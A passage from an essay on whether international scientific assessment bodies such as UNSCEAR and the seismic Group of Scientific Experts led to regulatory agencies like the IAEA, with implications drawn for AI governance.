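# Scientific assessment bodies as forerunners of international regulatory agencies

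## What assessment bodies and regulators do, and how one could lead to the other

Governments set up international scientific assessment bodies to review what researchers know about a problem and report it. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These bodies have no power over anyone's conduct. An international regulatory agency is a standing organisation that sets or applies rules for states or firms and has at least some operational powers, meaning authority to act as well as report. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Artificial intelligence has two assessment bodies, the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but no worldwide regulatory agency.

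An assessment body is the forerunner of an agency only if it helped to bring the agency about. Many bodies that came first did not, so even where scientists in the older fields reported before inspectors arrived, their reports may not have led to the inspections.

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" for public release, in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Public" excludes technical advice that officials commission for private use. Most assessment bodies' reports are also supposed to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so the scientists may describe options and consequences but may not recommend a choice.

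### The ladder of powers

Powers over conduct vary in degree and can be arranged as a ladder. The examples below come from *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021), which coded the treaties and related legal documents of 34 international organisations up to 2013.

| Rung | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Review knowledge and publish conclusions | The IPCC, whose findings bind no state |
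| Collect data by right | Require information from states or firms | Organisations that collect and circulate states' reports on their own compliance |
| Set standards | Adopt rules that members must follow | The UN Security Council, whose Resolution 1540 obliged all UN members to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction |
| Inspect | Send people to check on the spot | The International Monetary Fund, which has a right of on-site inspection |
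| Sanction | Impose costs on a member that breaks the rules | The African Union, which may apply military sanctions |

Testing a product and licensing it before use are similar to inspection, since both let an agency examine a particular activity and perhaps stop it. Monitoring means continuously collecting data about an activity or its effects, which is possible even where no rule exists. Verification means using data to check whether a party is keeping a rule that has already been agreed.

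Zürn and colleagues measure an organisation's authority by multiplying its autonomy from individual member states by the degree to which its decisions bind them. An organisation that scores zero on either therefore has no authority. The IPCC has considerable autonomy but binds nobody, so it has no authority on this measure. NATO's decisions bind its members tightly, but every member must consent to them, so the organisation has very little autonomy.

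Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, set a lower threshold for delegation. They say states delegate whenever two or more of them grant an international body authority to make decisions or take actions, even if the result is only non-binding advice. "Research and advice" is one of their eight types of delegated authority, which also include regulation, adjudication, and monitoring and enforcement. On their view, an assessment body already has a small grant of authority that governments might enlarge, whereas on the multiplicative view, governments that turn a panel into a regulator are doing something new. The multiplicative view seems to capture the practical difficulty better, and Bradley and Kelley themselves warn that arguments about one type of authority may not apply to another. For example, a government's willingness to pay for reports is weak evidence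 that it would admit inspectors.

Zürn and colleagues found that even the full organisations in their sample have relatively weak powers to check compliance and enforce rules. These organisations have most authority in setting agendas and settling disputes. A single agency may also divide its powers among several bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a technical secretariat and an executive council, but its conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member states, oversees enforcement and can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

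### Five routes from assessment to agency

Governments that face a technical danger often do not know where their own interests lie. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argues that uncertain officials turn to "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The officials adopt the network's account of the problem. Some of its members then win posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the original request for advice.

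An assessment body differs from an epistemic community because its members may agree on the evidence but disagree about what to do, and the rule against prescribing policy keeps any shared policy project out of their official work. But the body may include such a community or bring one together, and its work could then affect the creation of an agency in at least five ways.

**Scientific assessment settles disputed facts.** States can hardly negotiate a remedy while they disagree about whether there is a harm and what causes it. An agreed finding removes one reason for refusing to act, but it can also remove the case for acting. Haas cites the talks on international commodity agreements, where experts were coming to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed.

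An assessment body builds methods, networks and staff that an agency takes over. Governments then avoid starting from nothing, and the people who run the existing system have a reason to want the agency. The founding of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, is a similar case, although it involved operating organisations and no scientific panel. Johnson's *The Making of Global Governance*, the first chapter of *Organizational Progeny*, recounts how the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands grew tired of separate AIDS programmes in six international organisations and demanded a single agency. The staff of those six organisations had the know-how, so the governments had to let them lead the design.

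**Assessment supplies agreed measures that rules can use.** A rule that caps something needs a unit and a number. Clark and colleagues note that under some fisheries agreements, standing scientific committees recommend catch quotas to the member states. Once there is a quota, somebody has to count the catch, and that is work for an agency. The example also shows why it is hard to establish that assessment leads to regulation, since the treaties created those committees, and governments often ask for a number because they have already decided to regulate.

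**The assessment body raises an alarm that starts negotiations.** Haas expects governments to look for new advice after crises and failed policies, and expects experts to have most influence when governments are regulating a subject for the first time and have no settled views on it. But the crisis and the report often come at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one influenced the negotiators. Political change can also influence them. Stacy VanDeveer's case study, one of those Clark and colleagues introduce, found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the region's politics had changed, while the assessments themselves had changed much less.

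**Governments use assessment as a substitute for rules.** A panel costs little, answers public demand for action and requires no one to change their conduct. A government that opposes regulation can therefore sincerely support assessment, and can treat each report as a reason to wait for the next. In Johnson's account, the Reagan administration had a related motive for coming to prefer the IPCC to an advisory group that UN officials had launched without governments. But governments may lose control of the bodies they create. Johnson argues that a body protected from government interference in one task gains protection in others, and that governments find this protection hard to remove later.

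A single body can do several of these things, and they can conflict. A panel may settle the facts within five years, but referring the question to it may also let reluctant governments put off a decision for that time.

### When governments listen

All four routes towards an agency depend on governments taking some notice of the scientists. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied this in fields including water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that information changes decisions only if its users find it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

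Salience means that an assessment is relevant to a choice its users face and arrives in time to inform it. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is scientific plausibility. Officials usually cannot judge it directly, so they rely on proxies such as the scientists' reputations and the care taken in the review. Legitimacy concerns the fairness of the process, including who took part and whether their interests were considered. A serious failure on any one of these can undermine an assessment that does well on the others. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions of little use to them. Participants from developing countries questioned the early IPCC because it included too few of their scientists.

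Improving one attribute of an assessment often weakens another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but critics may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Excluding officials protects the scientists' credibility, but they may then answer questions that nobody in government has asked. Working closely with governments would help an assessment body prepare the way for a regulatory agency, but it can also weaken the trust that makes the body's findings valuable.

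Clark and colleagues add that all three attributes are necessary for influence but, even together, not sufficient. Their research team began by studying reports, but changed its approach midway after finding that in almost every case what mattered was the long process around the report, in which scientists and officials gathered data, argued and got used to one another. This complicates the history of agencies, because a working relationship is harder to trace into a treaty than a printed finding is.

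Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves (2022), in *Advanced scholarship*, cite several research groups who found that international regimes with organised scientific involvement produce more comprehensive commitments and better environmental outcomes than regimes without it. However, a regime can have comprehensive commitments without having inspectors, and governments may organise the science most thoroughly where they already mean to act. In his earlier essay, Haas conceded that the distribution of power among states strongly limits how far expert preferences become policy.

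### How often existing organisations help to found new ones

The best figures on the founding of international organisations come from Johnson, who drew a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a standard yearbook and recorded whether employees of existing organisations had helped design each one. They had in 65 per cent of cases. The share was zero for organisations founded before 1945, about 40 per cent for those founded from 1945 to 1949, and between roughly 55 and 80 per cent in each decade since then.

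These numbers show that governments are not the only designers of international organisations. They are much weaker evidence that assessment bodies produce agencies. "Taking part" can mean anything from supplying information, sponsoring conferences or drafting proposals to acting as the main creator. The count also includes the staff of any existing organisation, and most of these organisations have nothing to do with scientific assessment.

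Johnson names two conditions under which the pattern may fail. The first is when an issue bears directly on national security or survival. Governments then tend to keep the design to themselves and allow little international bureaucracy. The second is when governments form a small, capable and like-minded group, which can do without outside help. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an example. A few wealthy democracies led by the United States created it in the late 1980s, based on practices the US Treasury already had, and officials from Interpol and the International Monetary Fund had essentially no part in the negotiations. Only about 13 per cent of the sampled organisations deal with matters such as defence, energy or governance, but nuclear weapons fall in that category, and advanced AI may join them if governments come to see it chiefly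 as a source of military power.

### Telling a forerunner from a coincidence

Haas proposed a laborious method for showing that experts had influenced a policy. It involves identifying the experts and their beliefs, tracing what they did, finding the alternatives their influence ruled out, and testing rival explanations. When adapted to the founding of agencies, the method becomes four tests.

1. Did the assessment body exist before governments decided to create the agency?
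2. Did people, methods or equipment pass from the body to the agency?
3. Do the records of the negotiations cite the body's findings?
4. Would governments probably have created the agency anyway?

Governments may vote to create an agency years before it opens, so an assessment body that predates the opening did not necessarily prompt the vote. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, was established after states had voted to create the IAEA but before the agency opened. It therefore cannot have caused that vote, though it may have contributed afterwards.

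A transfer of people or equipment is the most solid evidence of a link between an assessment body and a regulator, since staff lists and technical manuals survive. It shows that the agency inherited something, though governments might have built the same agency with other people. Citations are weaker evidence, because delegates may quote a report to justify a position they already held, or may absorb its findings so completely that nobody cites it.

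The most important question is whether the agency would have been created without the scientific assessment, and this cannot be settled from documents. Comparing cases helps a little. Johnson compares organisations that exist with others that officials proposed but never got, such as the World Food Board of the late 1940s, whose failed plan inspired the World Food Programme some fifteen years later. Where governments were already pressing for an agency before the scientists reported, it would probably have been created anyway, perhaps later or in a different form.

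The well-known cases are known partly because something came of them, so they could not reliably show how often assessment bodies turn into agencies, even if every case had a clear verdict. According to Clark and colleagues, no comprehensive catalogue of global environmental assessments exists. They chose their cases to explore propositions and left hypothesis testing to later scholars. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases.

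Johnson's random sample avoids the bias towards famous cases, but it starts from existing organisations and works back to their parents, whereas a forecast has to start from potential parents. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been a hundred assessment bodies and five agencies, and that each agency grew out of a different assessment body. Every agency would have had a scientific forerunner, but an assessment body would have had only a one-in-twenty chance of becoming an agency.

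## Nuclear radiation: UNSCEAR and the founding of the IAEA

Two international bodies founded in the 1950s deal with the dangers of nuclear energy. UNSCEAR, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, assesses how much radiation people receive and how it affects their health. The IAEA checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. UNSCEAR first met in March 1956 and the IAEA opened in 1957, but the IAEA was proposed first.

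| Date | IAEA | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an atomic energy agency | – |
| 1 March 1954 | – | The Castle Bravo bomb test spreads fallout across the Pacific |
| 4 December 1954 | The UN General Assembly endorses the agency | – |
| March 1955 | The United States, Britain and Canada show five other governments a draft Statute | The Federation of American Scientists proposes a UN commission on fallout |
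| June 1955 | – | The United States proposes that the UN collect radiation data |
| 18 July 1955 | The Soviet Union agrees to join the negotiations | Britain backs the US proposal |
| 3 December 1955 | The General Assembly welcomes a conference on the Statute | The General Assembly creates the committee by resolution 913 (X) |
| March 1956 | – | First session |
| October 1956 | Governments adopt the Statute | – |
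| 1957 | The agency opens | – |
| 1958 | – | First report |

Governments endorsed the creation of the IAEA in a 1954 vote, one day short of a year before they created UNSCEAR. The formal decision came on 23 October 1956, when 81 countries adopted the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, as Goldschmidt recounts in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). This was still almost two years before UNSCEAR's first assessment, and the agency was already at work when that assessment appeared.

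The two projects also differed in subject, since the agency was to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and the committee was to study fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a weapons test. The General Assembly took up both on 3 December 1955. The United Nations' list of film footage from the meeting, *General Assembly (10th Session) 550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), records a vote on peaceful uses and then a separate vote on radiation. The General Assembly's record of the same meeting includes an argument over which states could attend the conference on the agency's Statute, which was unrelated to fallout.

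### The failed plan of 1946

Governments had already tried once to create a nuclear agency, and scientists had a formal part in that attempt. In January 1946 the General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada, to propose ways of controlling atomic energy and eliminating atomic weapons. According to the US Department of Energy, the groundwork for the US proposal began in Washington, where a committee under Dean Acheson appointed a board of consultants to work out a plan. In June the US representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and would not give up its veto.

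Members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission asked a Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. According to the commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the scientists found no basis "in the available scientific facts" for supposing that effective control was "not technologically feasible". They added that they had not discussed political feasibility, and they recommended no particular system.

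The press took this to mean that control was possible. *Towards Atomic Control* (1946), published in The Spectator within a week of the scientists' report, said that the committee had found control "technologically feasible". The magazine considered the signature of a Soviet scientist, Dr Alexandrov, more important news, since an American report had made the technical point months earlier. The scientists had said only that they knew of no technical fact that ruled control out, not that they had a system that would work.

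The commission then examined each stage of nuclear production, from the mine to the finished fuel, and asked what would stop a government from diverting material. It concluded that inspectors would be enough at mines and mills if they could go anywhere and do their own weighing and chemical analysis. At plants that separate uranium isotopes, an inspector would normally compare the material entering with the material leaving, but in 1946 those measurements were too unreliable to reveal a theft. The commission therefore wanted the international agency to appoint the managers of these plants, and also of plants that extract plutonium. It thought licences and periodic inspections were enough for small research reactors. It judged secret bomb-making almost impossible to detect, so the agency would have to prevent anyone from building up an unauthorised stock of nuclear fuel.

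This assessment led, step by step, to the design of an agency far more powerful than the IAEA has ever been. But Baruch had proposed his authority in June and the scientists reported only in September, so their work supported a plan that already existed. It did not save the plan. The Soviet representative would not discuss the commission's draft report, and even the governments that did discuss it failed to agree on wording to exclude the veto. Goldschmidt dates the failure of these first efforts to 1948. The case fits well with Johnson's warning that governments keep tight control over questions of national survival. The Soviet Union could accept that control was technically possible and still refuse to let foreigners run its plants while the United States alone had the bomb.

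### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium and fissionable material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would store it and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. The US State Department's confidential *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) calls the speech the agency's "genesis". It says the proposal was meant to counter a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons and perhaps draw some material away from bomb-making, and that it also reflected a real wish to help other countries.

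Eisenhower presented the lack of a world inspection system as an advantage, because governments could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" it would cause. He did not mention safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA now checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The State Department thought safeguards were at least implicit, since donated material had to be kept from being used in weapons again.

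The Soviet government at first demanded that all sides promise not to use nuclear weapons. In April 1954 it also objected, on technical grounds, that reactors that generate electricity produce material for bombs, so an agency that promoted them would increase the world's supply of bomb material. The scientists of 1946 had similarly written that most steps towards peaceful nuclear energy are also steps towards a weapon. The United States replied that safeguards could deal with the problem and suggested that experts from both countries study it.

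Meanwhile the United States negotiated over the agency without the Soviet Union, first with Britain and Canada and then also with France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal, several of which it chose because they produced uranium. In November 1954 the Soviet government stopped demanding a promise not to use nuclear weapons as a condition for talks on peaceful uses. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material.

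The Soviet government still wanted a weak agency, under which supplier countries would send nuclear material directly to the countries that requested it and the recipients would be responsible for looking after it. In late August 1955, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France and Czechoslovakia met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion of nuclear material. On 1 October, the Soviet government accepted an agency that would hold nuclear material itself and employ inspectors. The State Department thought the Geneva talks "may have been influential" in this change.

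This is the most direct evidence that scientists influenced the IAEA's design, but it is thin. The physicist I. I. Rabi, who led the US delegation, reported at the end of the talks that the Soviet experts had not denied that inspection could work but had shown no enthusiasm for it. The Soviet government may have changed its mind for other reasons. The talks were also a brief meeting between government delegations and had little in common with a standing assessment body.

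The safeguards in the final Statute owed more to what the United States, the main supplier, required. The draft of August 1955 mentioned inspection only in broad terms. Officials from the US Defense Department, State Department and Atomic Energy Commission then drafted a fuller system with the minimum safeguards they thought the United States needed before it could supply the agency with fuel. Fischer, who had been one of the negotiators, describes the Statute in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* as the work of diplomats and lawyers who took advice from scientists and borrowed from the charters of other organisations. Governments would almost certainly have created the same agency without UNSCEAR.

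### A committee to keep fallout apart from a test ban

UNSCEAR exists because of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test, and the fallout contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. *Political Fallout*, Higuchi's history of the fallout controversy, recounts how the Japanese authorities tried to reassure shoppers by checking tuna against the strictest radiation standards available. The checks found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic.

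A year later the Federation of American Scientists, an association concerned with the public effects of science, urged the US government to propose a UN commission on the hazards of bomb tests. Under the plan described in *FAS Proposes Study* (1955), the commission would measure the radiation from tests, evaluate its biological and genetic effects, establish an agreed danger threshold, and recommend to the General Assembly how to avoid exceeding it. The recommendations would not have been binding, but a later rule on testing would have needed such a threshold. *The Washington Post*, which had earlier called for a moratorium on tests, backed the federation's plan instead, hoping it would win wider approval.

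In June 1955, Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, made a narrower proposal that the UN bring together the world's scientific information on radiation. Britain supported him. In the House of Commons on 18 July, the Labour MP Arthur Henderson asked whether governments should stop testing until the investigation had reported. The minister, Mr Turton, replied that the proposal dealt with collating scientific material and that stopping the tests seemed "quite a different question" (Hansard, 1955).

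Higuchi finds that the United States and Britain sponsored a purely technical committee to keep the issue of fallout separate from that of a test ban. The two governments were clearly using assessment as a substitute for rules, although not every supporter of the committee had that motive. In the 1955 UN General Assembly debate on the committee, Australia's delegate saw no apparent cause for alarm so far but argued that measurements should begin at once because the genetic effects might take a hundred years to assess.

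The UN General Assembly established the committee in resolution 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union, Japan and India, were to send scientists. The committee would collect and compare national data and report by 1958. The resolution left out the parts of the federation's plan that came closest to regulation, so the committee would not set a danger threshold or recommend limits on testing.

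### How the committee's work escaped its purpose

The separation began to fail before UNSCEAR had reported. The United States and Britain had also commissioned studies from the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council, and both studies came out in June 1956. According to Higuchi, they were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but differed strongly on cancer from strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that collects in bone. Supporters of arms control cited this difference to argue that governments should suspend testing as a precaution.

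Inside UNSCEAR, American and British scientists had the most research to draw on and tried to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion. Japanese scientists resisted, helped by the discovery of highly contaminated rice in their country. So did a group of Soviet physicists and geneticists, who were also fighting at home against Lysenkoism, the officially favoured doctrine that rejected modern genetics. Their government wanted material for its campaign against Western tests. The sponsors evidently found it difficult to control a technical committee whose members came from rival states.

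In May 1958 Lodge, who had proposed UNSCEAR, warned Washington in a secret cable (*Telegram 1310 From USUN*) that the committee's coming report would probably increase opposition to testing. Few of its facts were new, and many came from the American academy's own study, but the UN's name would give them worldwide attention and authority. He expected the public to notice that people who lived on rice might receive five times as large a radiation dose to their bone marrow as milk drinkers, and that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic harm. On the draft's worst assumptions, continued testing could cause up to 30,000 cases of leukaemia and 170,000 bone tumours a year. He thought it would matter little that medical and natural sources accounted for most of the hazard. If the government was moving towards suspending tests, he wrote, it was of "overriding importance" to announce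 the change before the report came out.

The cable is good evidence because Lodge was writing in private, before the event, and had no reason to flatter the committee. It shows that at least one senior official expected a scientific report to narrow his government's choices. It does not establish that the report changed the policy, because the United States and Britain were already under pressure from the Soviet Union's announcement that March that it was suspending its own tests.

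The committee's members also disagreed over how close they could come to a recommendation. Soviet scientists wanted a direct call to end the contamination caused by test explosions. The majority preferred a paragraph, based on a Belgian draft, that described ending the contamination as one of several steps that would benefit human health. Lodge's mission thought readers would take even this as a call to suspend testing. Sweden's delegate later said the members had agreed on the science and differed mainly over what their terms of reference allowed them to say.

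### The debate of December 1958

After the report was published, governments had to decide what to do with the committee. The UN Secretary-General had suggested strengthening it. The ideas included more research projects, an international service to monitor radiation, an international laboratory, and experts and equipment for countries that needed them. A monitoring service would have let UNSCEAR gather its own data, a first small step towards operational powers.

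The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, took up the question on 5 December. The record of the meeting (UN General Assembly, 1958) shows that South Africa and the Soviet Union both opposed the expansion. South Africa's delegate argued that much of the existing hazard came from medical, industrial and other civilian uses of radiation. The IAEA's Statute already gave it the main responsibility for health and safety standards in that field, and it had budgeted for studies and conferences in 1959. The delegate therefore wanted UNSCEAR to continue, but not to become "an operating agency itself". The Soviet delegate said that UNSCEAR should remain a scientific body, and that a monitoring service or laboratory would distract it and duplicate the work of other organisations.

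France agreed, and proposed keeping the committee's budget at the 1958 level. It wanted the World Health Organization to handle medical radiation and to share the study of industrial uses with the IAEA and the International Labour Organisation. The United States thought the committee should set its own priorities but consult the IAEA closely. Sweden wanted to strengthen the committee's work on radiation. Despite their differences, these governments supported a resolution that continued UNSCEAR without adding to its terms of reference, and the General Assembly adopted it.

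So the IAEA gave governments a reason to keep UNSCEAR from expanding, and did not grow out of it. If governments had created the committee first and set up no other agency in the field for ten years, the Secretary-General's ideas might have had a better chance. But the argument about duplication applied to only part of the subject. South Africa's delegate accepted that fallout from weapons was clearly outside the IAEA's remit, so a service that monitored only fallout need not have competed with it. Some governments may have had other reasons for preferring a small committee. France was preparing its first nuclear test, and South Africa was a uranium producer that had helped to draft the IAEA's Statute.

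The outcome left UNSCEAR dependent on data from national governments, above all the United States. The American delegate told the meeting that about 20 per cent of the reports and papers the committee had received came from his country. The United States had also helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples, and trained people from ten countries to take measurements. The delegate noted with approval that the committee's estimates of radiation doses closely matched those in the American academy's 1956 study. The two groups had drawn on much of the same evidence, however, so the match does not necessarily show that they had reached the right answer independently.

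India complained that a few countries had supplied most of the data and that these were "grossly inadequate" for calculating world averages. Countries disagreed about how much strontium-90 had fallen on the densely populated northern latitudes where the committee had found most of it. India also regretted that the committee had received nothing from "a large part of the world", probably meaning mainland China, which was then outside the UN. One delegate had already raised this problem in the 1955 UN General Assembly debate, objecting that the draft resolution would prevent the committee from looking at information from anyone except UN member states.

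### The test ban and safety standards

UNSCEAR did not lead to an agency, but Higuchi argues that a new understanding of fallout, which the committee's work helped to produce, influenced the nuclear powers' decisions to suspend testing in late 1958. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed within the testing country. Higuchi interprets the treaty as a measure against pollution as well as the arms race, and its terms support this, since it stopped most of the fallout but let weapons development continue.

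It is hard to say how much credit UNSCEAR deserves for the test ban treaty. During the suspension of testing, scientists and residents in places like Minnesota and Wales tested their own food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances had a weak basis. American and Soviet engineers were also learning to test underground, so a ban on atmospheric tests would restrict the military much less. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed, so concern about fallout clearly did not stop either country. In Higuchi's account, both the norm against fallout and the new testing technique were needed to produce the treaty. UNSCEAR contributed to the norm, along with national academies, protesters and housewives worried about milk.

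The treaty also created no agency. Scientific assessment had helped to produce a binding rule, but each party relied on its own means of detecting violations, and an international verification body came only with the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Governments could do without inspectors because a large explosion in the open air is easy to detect from a distance.

The committee's influence on radiation safety was less visible and more lasting, because it became part of a division of labour. UNSCEAR estimates doses and risks. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a non-governmental expert body founded in 1928, recommends limits on exposure. The IAEA and other agencies turn the recommendations into standards, which national governments can write into law. Delegates already referred to parts of this arrangement in the 1958 debate. The American delegate expected the report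 to give safety experts a better basis for regulations, and the Swedish delegate spoke of agencies that had to apply the commission's principles in practice.

The commission also influenced UNSCEAR. France's delegate expected UNSCEAR to revise parts of its report once the commission had issued new exposure limits. UNSCEAR supplies evidence to a regulatory system that other bodies built. Exposure limits existed before the committee and would have continued without it, so UNSCEAR probably gave them a firmer basis without being the reason they existed.

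### The IAEA's powers in 1957 and after

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it was much weaker than the agency the UN commission had designed in 1946, and weaker than it is today.

| Power | Agency proposed in 1946 | IAEA in 1957 | IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running plants | Manage the most dangerous plants in every country | None over national plants | None over national plants |
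| Collecting data | Reports from all governments | Records of projects under safeguards | Accounts of all nuclear material in peaceful use in member states without nuclear weapons |
| Setting standards | Conditions attached to licences | Safety standards, binding on projects that the agency assists | Much the same |
| Inspecting | Full access to declared plants, with air and ground surveys for secret ones | Projects the agency assists, or plants that governments submit | All declared material in peaceful use in those states |
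| Sanctioning | Punishments that no government could veto | Suspend assistance and report violations to the UN Security Council | Much the same |

In 1957 the agency's inspectors had the formal right to visit a site under safeguards at any time, examine its records and question its staff. But a country came under these rules only if it accepted the agency's help or asked for safeguards, alone or as part of a deal with another country. Fischer describes the original safeguards as designed chiefly for individual plants or supplies of fuel. A government could accept inspection at one reactor and build an uninspected one next to it. The bank of donated uranium at the centre of Eisenhower's speech never became the agency's main business. Fischer writes that by 1958 political and technical changes had made it impracticable to begin some of the main tasks in the Statute.

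The IAEA gained wider powers after governments had seen the limits of its first system. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to look for common ground on arms control. In 1968 governments approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers took on no such obligation. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind inspections that rest mainly on this treaty, which came into force thirteen years after the agency opened.

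Even the broader system depended on what governments declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, and governments then agreed to strengthen the safeguards. They had also strengthened the agency's work on reactor safety after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Fischer, who worked at the IAEA for more than twenty years, concluded that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while things went well and gave it more to do after something had gone wrong.

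## Nuclear test detection: the seismic experts whose system became an agency

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed governments to keep testing nuclear weapons underground. A deep explosion can leave its radioactive debris below the surface, so observers in other countries have to detect it by its seismic waves. Earthquakes produce similar waves. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent twenty years designing and testing a system to record these waves. An international organisation in Vienna now runs that system, which makes this the clearest case of an expert group acting as the forerunner of an agency.

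### The Geneva plan of 1958

Scientists had already designed one such system in 1958, in less than two months and with very little data. The United States had carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, code-named Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who worked on test detection for decades, recounts the confusion that followed. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the explosion had been detected at distances of up to 400 kilometres. After seismologists objected, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska, although that recording showed many other signals of similar size the same day. The distance mattered because it determined how many stations a test ban would need inside the Soviet Union.

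In spring 1958 President Eisenhower and the Soviet government agreed by letter to let scientists study how to detect nuclear tests. The resulting Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July with specialists from four Western and four communist countries (Schmalberger 1991, *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The experts were not to negotiate a ban.

The experts soon agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions above ground. For underground tests they adopted an American idea known as "first motion". An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be a push away from the source. An earthquake pushes the ground outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so only some seismometers should record a push first.

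The conference proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, each with about thirty specialists. Each land post would also have a group of about ten seismometers. The experts expected the network to recognise 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, which is about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts thought would take 20 visits a year and the Americans 100.

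The conference called its system "technically feasible", and treaty negotiations began in Geneva on 31 October. But the method for recognising underground explosions relied on data from a single test, Rainier. Data from later American tests showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. A new theory also suggested that a country could reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by detonating it in a large cavity. Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data because they had entered the talks on the basis of the experts' report.

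By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The two sides settled for the partial ban, and nobody built the control posts. Schmalberger thinks that arguments about verification could also hide a lack of political will, which is plausible here because the remaining gap was so small. The experts had still made matters worse by settling a scientific question too early and then leaving the diplomats to argue over the corrections.

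### A standing group without a treaty

Seismologists continued to work on the problem in their own countries. In 1965 Sweden proposed an exchange of seismic data that became known as the "detection club". In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large array of seismometers in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. NORSAR, the Norwegian research institute that operates the array, later became one of the main contributors to the international system.

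Experts also met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the idea, and on 22 July 1976 the conference, now called the Conference on Disarmament, established the Group of Scientific Experts.

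The group's task was to specify an international monitoring system, made up of a global network of seismic stations, links for sending their data, and centres to analyse it, and to work out what the centres would cost. It had no mandate to negotiate a test ban. Its early members came from countries that included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, India, Pakistan and both German states. The conference also invited non-member countries such as Norway and Australia.

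The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a comprehensive ban in 1977 but suspended them in 1980, and serious negotiations did not resume until 1994. The group was able to meet throughout, partly because taking part committed a government to nothing. A government that opposed a ban could send its seismologists to Geneva and could probably cite their work as evidence that it was making an effort. The United States and Britain had used UNSCEAR in much the same way.

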